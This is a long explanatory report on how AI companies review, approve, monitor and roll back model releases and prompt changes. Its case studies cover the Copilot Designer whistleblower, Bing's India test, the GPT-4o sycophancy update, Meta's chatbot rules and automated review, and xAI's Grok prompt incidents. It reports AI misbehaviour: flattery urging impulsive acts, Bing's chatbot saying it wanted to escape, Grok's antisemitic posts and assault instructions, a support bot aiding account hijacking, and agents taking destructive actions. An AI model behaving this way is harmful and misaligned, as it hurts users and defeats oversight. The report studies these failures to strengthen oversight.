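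OpenAI's required safeguards include new monitoring that, Constantin reports, adds about 20% to the computing needed and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Accepting that much extra computing shows that OpenAI takes its threshold seriously. But the threshold concerned cyberattacks, and no published threshold would have covered an equally serious fault in an image editor.

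### Whether safety needs its own reviewers

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has answered criticism of the company by saying that safety is everyone's job. This view has some merit, because the engineers who build a feature understand it best and can fix a fault sooner than an outside reviewer might notice it. Employees outside a safety department may also assume that the department will find the problems. If the department writes reports but has no power to stop a launch, it may help the company's reputation more than it protects users.

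The opposing argument is that a team's incentives can lead it to approve a harmful release. Suppose a feature would earn $3 million and has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, mostly to people who never used the product. The expected harm is $5 million, which is more than the feature would earn. But if fines and lost customers would cost the company only a fifth of the harm, its own expected loss is $1 million, and the launch looks like a $2 million gain. Even a careful, honest team with a deadline and a bonus tied to usage can wrongly approve it. A reviewer whose job doesn't depend on the launch is more likely to count the $4 million of expected harm that the company wouldn't pay for.

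For similar reasons, companies usually don't let the same employee request and approve a payment. The person requesting it has an interest in the answer, so someone else decides. Dividing the duties also makes clear who is responsible if something goes wrong. When everyone is responsible for safety but nobody in particular has to sign off, each person can reasonably believe that somebody else checked.

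An engineer who has no formal power to stop a launch can still object, but may face retaliation. A former xAI engineer, who now heads a think tank on AI safety, sued the company in 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The allegation alone doesn't establish why xAI dismissed him, but it illustrates why Musk's approach, which relies on everybody to speak up, requires protection for those who do. That could perhaps be something like Anthropic's anonymous reports and its promise not to retaliate.

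A separate team is no guarantee either, because the company can reorganise it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. The conflicting accounts made it hard for outsiders to establish whether one of the industry's best-known safety teams still existed. A company would find it harder to remove a named approver with published powers without outsiders noticing.

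Separate reviewers inside the company also share its interest in doing well, so some companies have brought in outsiders. OpenAI, for example, named four groups as embedded assessors in November. These groups assess and publish their findings, but the company still decides whether to release a model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants the law to go further and require testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

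### What software teams found about approval boards

The best-known evidence against separate approval comes from ordinary software. DORA, a research programme now part of Google, has surveyed tens of thousands of people about how their organisations build and release software. At many large companies, a committee called a change advisory board had to approve each change before it went live. Accelerate, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that teams which needed approval from a board or manager outside the team released changes less often, took longer to get them to users, and took longer to restore service after a failure. Their changes were no less likely to fail. DORA's 2019 report again found no evidence that formal outside approval reduced failures.

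One likely reason is that a board can't learn much about a change from a short form. Another is that waiting for approval makes releases larger. If a team makes 20 changes a week and the board meets every four weeks, 80 changes go live together. When something breaks, engineers have 80 possible causes to investigate, whereas a team that releases each change separately usually has one.

Forsgren and colleagues preferred automated tests and review by another engineer on the team, which divides duties because the person who approves a change did not write it. They also thought people outside the team could help manage risk, as long as those people didn't inspect every change. Their findings therefore support Musk's complaint about powerless departments more than they support having no separate reviewers.

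The findings also come from surveys, which can show that boards and slow releases go together but can't easily show that one causes the other. An organisation with fragile old systems may set up a board because its changes keep failing. The board might then prevent some failures and still appear useless when the organisation is compared with others that never needed one.

A bigger difficulty in applying the results to AI is DORA's definition of a failure, which is a change that damaged the service and needed a fix, such as an update that crashes a shopping site. The company notices such a crash within minutes, loses money itself and can usually restore the old version. An image editor that puts a stranger into a bikini would not count as a failure under this definition. The person in the picture bears most of the harm, and restoring the old version does not remove copies that other people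 have saved. In the example of the $3 million feature, the team misjudged the launch because other people bore most of the cost. The company bears much more of the cost of an outage, so the team already has a strong reason to be careful and an outside approver adds less.

A change board may approve hundreds of routine changes, spending a few minutes on each, while a release committee at an AI company might make a dozen large decisions a year, with a file of test results prepared for each. DORA's results are a good reason not to send every adjustment of a filter or system prompt to such a committee, and to be wary of any committee that meets rarely and reads only summaries. They provide much less evidence about whether a second person should approve a change that brings new risks.

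An AI company can follow DORA's advice on small changes and still give a named person outside the product team the power to refuse a large one. Measuring whether that person prevents harm would require data from many organisations on what they approved, what they refused and what happened afterwards. DORA had data of this kind, which researchers studying AI releases mostly lack.

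## Cases in which reviewers were hurried, overruled or mistaken

Most of the public evidence on how approval fails at AI companies comes from individual cases, which outsiders usually hear about because an employee complained, a document leaked or users noticed something odd. Some of these cases show in detail how review fails, but they can't show how often, because reviewers who stop a bad launch rarely make the news.

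### An engineer's reports about Microsoft's image generator

In early December 2023, according to GeekWire, Microsoft engineering lead Shane Jones found what he believed was a way round the safeguards in DALL·E 3. OpenAI built the model, and Microsoft used it in its own image generator, Copilot Designer. Jones reported the fault to Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI. He did, kept testing, and came to think the problems went well beyond one loophole. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. His manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the post, and he reluctantly did.

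Microsoft may have sent Jones to OpenAI because few of its own staff could examine the model. Only a few Microsoft teams had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's technology, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Lokmat Times. But Microsoft ran Copilot Designer and could have tightened the filters or withdrawn the tool without changing the model.

In late January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. Jones wrote to Washington state's attorney general and to US senators, calling the images an example of the abuse he had been worried about. His description does not imply that somebody had used his loophole to make them. According to TechRound, Microsoft replied that the techniques he had reported did not get past its safety filters.

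In March, Jones sent new letters about a different fault to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Copilot Designer could produce harmful pictures that the user had not asked for (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). The prompt "car accident", for instance, sometimes returned a picture that included a sexually objectified woman. Jones wanted Microsoft to take the tool off the market until it was safer. Microsoft thanked him for his testing and said it had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels. This reply was odd because Jones had begun by reporting internally, though the company may have meant a different channel.

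Microsoft soon blocked several prompts, including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", and warned users that they could lose access for repeated violations, according to The Decoder (2024). The tool also began to refuse requests for pictures of children playing assassins with assault rifles, but it still made violent car-crash scenes. Blocking phrases can stop a user who asks for something forbidden, but it does little when the model adds harmful content to an innocent request, because other innocent requests will use different words. Checking the finished picture would work better in those cases. Jones said that safeguards in ChatGPT, which is made by Microsoft's closest partner, OpenAI, already prevented many of the problems.

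### The Bing test in India

Jones had to ask others to withdraw the product. A year earlier, Microsoft had reportedly run a test without consulting the one body set up to review it.

That body was the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft ran jointly with OpenAI. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up its processes in 2021 and agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review. The review had to happen before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in another product.

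In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its search engine, Bing, in India without their knowledge, according to an April 2026 investigation in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft proceeded without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

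The test did reveal problems with the chatbot. By November 2022, people in India were posting complaints about it, which were still online the next year when Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* drew attention to them. Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days, the chatbot had told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Fortune, 2023).

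Semafor reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before releasing it. Microsoft has also said that the joint board's process covered GPT-4. Both statements could be true of the public launch but not of the test in India. Even so, the complaints from India evidently didn't lead Microsoft to fix the behaviour before February. A staged rollout protects the wider public only if somebody collects the first users' reports and can delay the next stage.

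After the strange conversations became public, Microsoft changed the restrictions on Bing's chatbot. It also conceded that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment", though the Indian users could have told it about this use months earlier.

The claim that Microsoft bypassed the board is harder to verify than the users' complaints, which were public, because it rests on interviews and internal documents reported by The New Yorker.

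### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, went through the company's normal checks. The update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, newer data, and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

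Staff had discussed this risk, known as sycophancy, for some time, and OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said only that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because those users liked it.

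That reaction was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked it partly by the same measure. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on both. If an update made 30 conversations in 100 slightly more pleasant and one dangerously agreeable, the average rating would go up, and the person in the dangerous conversation might well give a thumbs-up too. The expert testers judged the answers by a different standard, so their doubts deserved more weight than a few extra favourable ratings would have.

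Still, the decision was a hard one. Testers who spend hours with every new model presumably find something odd in most of them, and a company that cancelled an update for every vague doubt would release very little. But OpenAI could have held this update for a few days, asked the testers which conversations had bothered them, and written a test based on those.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and by the following Monday OpenAI was restoring the old version. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it had expected the change to be subtle. It later called the launch "the wrong call". It promised that problems with a model's personality could block a launch, began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

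Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes further explanations from two employees. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If the system message contributed, testing the model without it could have missed part of the fault.

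### The rules for Meta's chatbots

Testers can't grade a chatbot's answers until somebody has decided which answers are acceptable. Meta set out its rules in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages for the staff and contractors who built and trained its chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. In August 2025, Reuters reported that it allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Global News republished the report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

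*Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that the rules prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during role play or describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. But they let a chatbot praise a child's attractiveness, and one of their examples involved an eight-year-old. Distinctions this fine suggest that the people who wrote the rules had thought about children and still set the limit in an indefensible place.

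The rules also let a chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, even though they banned hate speech. A chatbot could make up a story about a living royal having a sexually transmitted infection if it added that the story was untrue. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, it could show her holding an enormous fish instead. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a company letting a user post troubling material is different from the company producing it. Some of Meta's rules would have been easier to defend if they had applied to users' posts.

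Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages about children were errors that contradicted the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to release the new version. The Decoder reported that Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as conversations about self-harm. EPIC, a US privacy advocacy group, notes that Meta acted only after several news outlets reported on the chatbots.

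If Stone is right, Meta had policies that banned this behaviour and working instructions that allowed some of it. An error in the working instructions can spread to every later check. A grader who followed them would have passed a romantic reply to a child, and a classifier trained on those grades would have learned to let such replies through. A red teamer who reported one could have been told that it broke no rule. More testing would only have confirmed that the chatbots were doing what Meta's document allowed. The best chance to catch the mistake came when the approvers read the document. A child protection specialist with the power to reject that section would probably have done so.

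### Two hurried launches and an overcorrection

ChatGPT's success put commercial pressure on its competitors. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. The following month, Bloomberg reported that one employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it, and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that concluded Bard wasn't ready. Google said in its defence that senior leaders had approved only a limited experiment.

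The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, and that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The model's flattery in 2025 came from a later update, not from the hurried tests, so this case is better evidence of a poor process than of a harmful result.

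In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people. O'Brien noted that this followed an outcry over how the chatbot depicted race, including pictures of people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. A test that measured only the variety of people would have scored those pictures well. Testing a few dozen historical prompts would probably have exposed the problem.

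### What would have prevented each failure

Most of these failures had more than one cause. One way to sort them is by the single change that would most likely have prevented each.

| Case | Main cause | Change most likely to have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Designer, 2023–24 | No power to stop | Sending Jones's reports to someone who could withdraw the product |
| Bing in India, 2022 | No power to stop | Making it impossible to deploy the model without the board's recorded approval |
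| Bard, 2023 | No power to stop, made worse by haste | Letting the risk assessors block the launch |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Too little time | Setting the date after the tests |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Tests that missed the fault | Testing historical requests |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Tests that missed the fault | Testing for flattery |
| Meta's chatbot rules, 2025 | Bad rules, properly approved | Letting a child-protection specialist reject them |

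More time would have helped in fewer of these cases than testers' complaints might suggest. Jones had already found the faults he wanted fixed, and Meta's approvers had already accepted the rules. But the table probably understates the damage done by rushing, because overruled reviewers can leak their findings to a newspaper, while nobody knows what staff would have found in the tests they had no time to run.

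Some of these classifications are debatable. The Deployment Safety Board had formal authority, but Microsoft could deploy a model without asking it. The GPT-4o update could also count as a case of reviewers with no power to stop a launch, since giving the expert testers a veto might have been enough to prevent it. But they would have had to use that veto based on little more than a feeling, when nearly all the results looked good. A bad score on a flattery test would have made the decision much easier.

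### Meta automates its risk reviews

Three months before Reuters published Meta's chatbot rules, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that the company was automating much of its product risk review and, according to internal documents, intended to automate up to 90% of it. Until then, human risk assessors had to approve any update to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp before it reached billions of users. They checked whether it might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content.

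Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks them to. eMarketer, citing The Information, noted that privacy staff might also lose the authority to delay a launch. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

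Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" in an interview with IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, and said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He said that people write rules in advance, for example on when a product must delete data, and that software applies them and sends anything it flags or the rules don't cover to a person.

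The two accounts differ less than Sherman suggested. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, and said the process would begin with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. If a person wrote the rule and nobody looks at the project, whether "a human made the decision" depends partly on how the phrase is defined. It matters more to users whether the software can detect a project that the rules don't fit.

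The software relies on information from the product team. The team that wanted to put the Restyle button under everybody's photographs could truthfully answer that the model, filters and data handling would stay the same, and a questionnaire about those things might lead to a low-risk rating. xAI argued similarly when it said that @Grok was only another way to reach existing services. An experienced reviewer would be more likely to ask whose photographs people would be editing.

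Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges its product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises". EPIC argues that judging these risks takes expertise from several disciplines, and that automation cannot make up for flawed policies. The chatbot rules support the second point, because software that applied them perfectly would have approved romantic conversations with children.

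There is a good case for automating part of the work. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, said that automation could reduce duplicated effort, provided that people checked it. Software can apply a known rule consistently to hundreds of forms, a task that can bore a human reviewer. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by its chief privacy officer (Protti, 2026). Many of them must concern changes that hardly anybody would worry about.

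At that volume, however, even a low error rate lets many faulty projects through. If software handled 27,000 of 30,000 annual reviews and wrongly cleared 1% of its projects, it would make 270 mistakes a year. Auditors who checked a random 5% of those projects and recognised every mistake they saw would find about 13. This would give Meta a useful estimate of its error rate but leave more than 250 faulty projects undetected.

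In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk organisation, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Protti told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". In a public account published in March 2026, Protti describes software that fills in forms, looks up legal requirements and scans product proposals and code for problems. The stated aim is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which supports a central point of the NPR report. Protti also says that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts check its accuracy. This sounds like more human involvement than the instant decisions of 2025, unless the experts check only a sample. Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rate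 or comparison with the old system.

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that turned out to have a serious fault. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that hackers could simply ask the assistant to change the email address on somebody else's account. They could then reset the password. Whittaker (2026) reports in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the abuse went on for months and affected accounts without two-factor authentication. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, attributes it to a failure to verify email addresses during password resets. Meta has fixed the fault.

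A tester who thought like a thief would have tried this trick early, so the case probably belongs with the tests that missed a fault. It doesn't show that automated risk review was to blame, since human reviewers might have missed the problem too.

InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026) relays broader figures that Reuters obtained in August 2026. Changes to Meta's internal code had risen by 220% in a year, and new or updated features that reached users by 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks had risen by 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them by 70%. If all four figures cover the same period, incidents per feature rose by only about 3% (1.40 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 1.03), but the time spent on incidents per feature rose by 25%, which suggests that the incidents had become worse or harder to fix.

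*Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta blamed AI agents in internal documents for some large destructive actions, and cancelled a second round of layoffs after its agents underdelivered. These reports mainly concern how Meta writes and runs its software, and they can't be used to separate the effects of AI agents from those of automated risk review. Meta's audits could provide much better evidence if the company published how often automated review had cleared a project that a human reviewer would have stopped.

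## Changes made after launch

The operator of a live chatbot can change its answers without retraining the model. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became "low fertility rates", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The quickest way to make such a change is to edit the system prompt, because a new sentence there can alter every answer within minutes.

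Editing a system prompt can also change answers that the operator did not mean to change. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper asked Grok 41 political questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used. By 11 July 2025, more than half the answers had moved to the right, in line with Musk's complaints. About a third had moved to the left, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because a chatbot's answers vary between runs, but an operator who edits a prompt to correct one answer should expect others to change as well.

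### From a change request to a public account

A careful operator starts by having the person who wants a change write a request that sets out the new wording, the reason for it, the products it will affect and how to undo the change. Writing down the reason is a useful test, because one like "stop the chatbot citing criticism of our owner" is hard to defend once a colleague has to read it.

A second person then approves the request. The software should refuse any change without this approval, whoever makes it. The reviewer needs to read the whole prompt as the model will receive it, because a harmless new line may conflict with an old one. Reviewers still miss problems. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's programming tool to three changes. One contained a bug that made the tool lose track of its own reasoning.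 Several human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test failed to catch the bug, and it affected users from 26 March to 10 April.

The next control is automatic regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. In ordinary software, a single failed test usually indicates a fault, but a language model may fail a test one day and pass it the next without having changed. *CASPER* (2026) therefore builds on a proposal by Ma and colleagues to compare results for groups of similar requests. This avoids treating one odd answer as a fault and reveals a collapse in one kind of answer that the overall average could hide.

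Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, found that adding generic rules to the prompt of a small model, Qwen 2.5, cut its score from 26 out of 30 to 9 on a test of answering questions from supplied documents. Stricter instructions about output format improved results on a different task, data extraction. The 30 cases were variations on a smaller set, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often such drops happen in commercial chatbots, but it is a good reason to test even a one-sentence addition to a prompt that looks obviously helpful.

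*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes running a fixed test suite automatically whenever the operator changes the model, the prompt templates or how the system ranks retrieved documents. The suite would include cases that had gone wrong before. Commey recommends keeping 50 to 200 test cases, few enough to run on every change. By the rule of three, 200 clean results rule out failure rates above about 1.5%, so a suite of this size can catch common faults but may miss rare ones.

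Whether a review catches a problem can depend on which tests the operator chooses, as a change to Claude Code's system prompt shows. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. While investigating complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests for every change to that prompt.

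After testing, engineers release the new version in stages, the first of which is called a canary. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. The operator compares the canary's results with those of the old version over the same period. Comparing them with the previous day's results is riskier, because the day's news alone may lead a chatbot on a social network to produce more hateful replies.

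During and after the rollout, the operator monitors the product against preset limits, and somebody on duty has the authority to act when it crosses one. Google suggests tracking no more than about a dozen measures, because staff start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. Standard measures such as error codes and response times don't help much with a chatbot's content, because a hateful reply counts as a success if the server delivers it quickly and without an error. The operator therefore also needs a classifier or a person to check samples of the replies.

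If the product exceeds a limit, the operator rolls it back to the last approved version. The rollback is quick only if someone has kept that version and practised restoring it. Hilton (2017), an engineer at Google, wrote that the company's reliability teams assume every new release may contain bugs, which is a good reason to prepare the rollback before launch.

Finally, the operator publishes an account of what changed and when, which checks missed the fault, and what it will do differently. In its account, Anthropic gives the dates of all three changes, quotes the instruction that caused trouble, and admits that its own tests did not at first reproduce what users had reported. Outsiders can use these details to judge whether the proposed remedy addresses the fault.

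### Two unapproved edits to Grok's prompt

In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had added it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, but did not say when it had gone live. Nolan says only that the block was brief.

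The missing control was approval by a second person. Babuschkin offered no new remedy, and said that "the system is working as it should" because xAI had left its prompts open for users to inspect. That openness helped, since users found the instruction and xAI removed it. But they could find it only after it had gone live, and it was unusually easy to recognise as a problem because it was clumsy and named the company's owner. Babuschkin also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". If new employees may misjudge what is acceptable, that is a reason to have somebody else approve their changes.

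At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of @Grok, the account that replies to posts on X. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes how users who asked about a dog or a baseball player's record received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that its existing code review for prompt changes "was circumvented".

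The statement gave no end time. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says the behaviour lasted several hours that Wednesday, and *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reports that the chatbot seemed normal the next day. However, on 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. If xAI is right, the change may have affected some answers for longer than a few hours.

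xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

These were sensible responses to the fault as xAI described it. But the company did not explain how the employee had got round the review, so outsiders could not judge whether the new checks would prevent it from happening again. Publishing the prompt also reveals only one of the ways to steer a chatbot. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected the company was using other methods, such as further training.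 Babuschkin replied "Good point" when somebody called for openness about those methods too.

### Sixteen hours in July

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI edited its published prompt over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a separate change went live in the code that passes material to @Grok. xAI said this code unexpectedly added old instructions it no longer used.

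On 8 July, @Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Members of Congress wrote in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025) that @Grok had repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour. xAI disabled @Grok at about 3:13 p.m., roughly 16 hours after the change.

xAI's explanation was much more detailed than its statement in May. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it, and the Dutch web page *groks instructies* carries a fuller copy. Engineers ran experiments to find out which of the old instructions had caused the replies, and blamed three. Grok was to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. In a thread that already contained antisemitic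 posts, following those instructions meant adding another.

The missing control was a regression test of the whole system after this change. xAI said that it tests each new model, then tests it again as part of @Grok, with red teaming and simulated X users. But the July update did not involve a new model, and it is unclear from xAI's description whether anyone ran those tests on it. A small test would probably have been enough. If one hostile thread in ten drew a hateful reply, a test of 50 such threads would have had a 99.5% chance of producing at least one hateful reply.

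xAI deleted the old instructions, reran its tests with simulations of the threads that had gone wrong, and added monitoring and pre-release checks. Its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, later assured lawmakers that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", confined to the software connecting Grok to X, according to Jewish Insider.

Musk's explanation differed from that of xAI, which had said that the cause was independent of the underlying model. In a post on 12 July, which Maginative reproduces, he said he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both explanations could be true if the old instructions brought out a tendency the model had learned in training, but in that case the tendency remained after the instructions were deleted.

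The Decoder attributes the incident to the published instruction to be politically incorrect, and reports that xAI removed it, then restored it on 15 July. Restoring it makes sense if xAI trusted its own diagnosis, since the company had blamed three other lines. It was still risky a week after the incident, because one of those lines was so similar.

### Whether the promises made in May would have caught the fault

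On the morning of 8 July, about seven hours before xAI switched @Grok off, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that people were criticising a new instruction in xAI's published prompts to assume that the media were biased. The programmer Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending the politically correct was nowhere in the history of the published prompts, so these critics could not have seen it there. xAI updated the published prompts by hand, and Willison recommended updating them automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

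Automatic publication might still not have revealed the fault if it had copied only the prompt file, because the code added the old instructions afterwards. Some of those instructions had been public before, in a different combination. Newsday quoted "You are extremely skeptical" from the prompt that xAI published in May, and the same sentence reappeared in July.

xAI's promise of stricter review had a similar gap: it was meant to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, but the July update changed code elsewhere in the system. xAI has not blamed that update on an employee evading review, so the new rule may have worked as intended. A code reviewer might not have realised that the update would add anything to the prompt.

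A simple automatic check could have covered both gaps. Just before sending the standing instructions to the model, the software could compute their hash and compare it with the hash of the approved version. Any added sentence would change the hash, and the software could then block the release. This would ensure that the model received the same instructions the reviewers had read, though not that those instructions were any good.

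The monitoring team is harder to excuse, because its job was to respond to bad answers whatever their cause. xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, so at least three hours passed before it disabled @Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that Grok's account posted that evening that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts "since being made aware of the content", and credited X's users with helping to identify the problem. Either the team promised in May was not fully working, or it had no limit at which it had to act. At 100 hateful replies an hour, Grok would have reached even a limit of ten in six minutes.

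The members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had actually introduced after May, and whether tests before either update had shown any warning signs. In response to a separate letter from House members, Lim promised additional testing before release, which addressed the July fault more directly than anything xAI had promised in May.

### The case for releasing quickly

Heavy review of every change would make some of these problems worse. If OpenAI had needed two weeks to approve a prompt edit, it could not have curbed ChatGPT's flattery overnight in April 2025.

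Live use also reveals things that tests miss. OpenAI concluded from the same episode that real-world use helps it notice subtle changes in tone and learn what matters most to users. Anthropic's tests and its employees' use of Claude Code had failed to reproduce the faults that customers were reporting, so another month of the same tests would probably not have helped.

The best argument for speed, and against slow change boards, is that faults are easier to trace in small releases. Anthropic's three changes affected different users on different schedules, and together they looked like a general decline. Three changes that can each be on or off give eight possible combinations, and ten give 1,024.

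But releasing quickly does not guarantee quick repair, because someone must also recognise the fault and be willing to give up whatever the change was meant to achieve. Another of Anthropic's changes reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default, to save time. Users began complaining soon after it went live on 4 March. The tool had become less capable but still worked, and Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find. It reversed the change on 7 April.

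An urgent fix can itself introduce a fault. A reasonable rule would let the engineer on duty restore an approved version without asking anybody but require a second person and a short regression suite for new wording. Automatic tests on 200 cases might take a few minutes, so this need not slow an emergency repair much.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Rollback works well when the harm stops once the fault is fixed. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic restored the earlier behaviour and reset its customers' usage limits. Some customers had lost time or had bad code to correct, but most could repair the damage themselves.

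The replies that @Grok posted in July were harder to undo because they were public. After xAI removed the faulty instructions, it found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched the web when asked for its surname. The search could turn up the viral joke about "MechaHitler", according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025). xAI had to adjust its prompts again, this time to deal with the publicity from the earlier fault.

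Some replies were dangerous to particular people. Jewish Insider reports that on 8 July, @Grok gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Congressman Gottheimer, 2025) also describes instructions for raping users of the site. xAI could delete those posts, but that could not make readers forget them or make the man they named feel safe at home. A private chatbot can also do lasting harm if someone leaves a job or stops taking medication on its advice before the operator corrects it.

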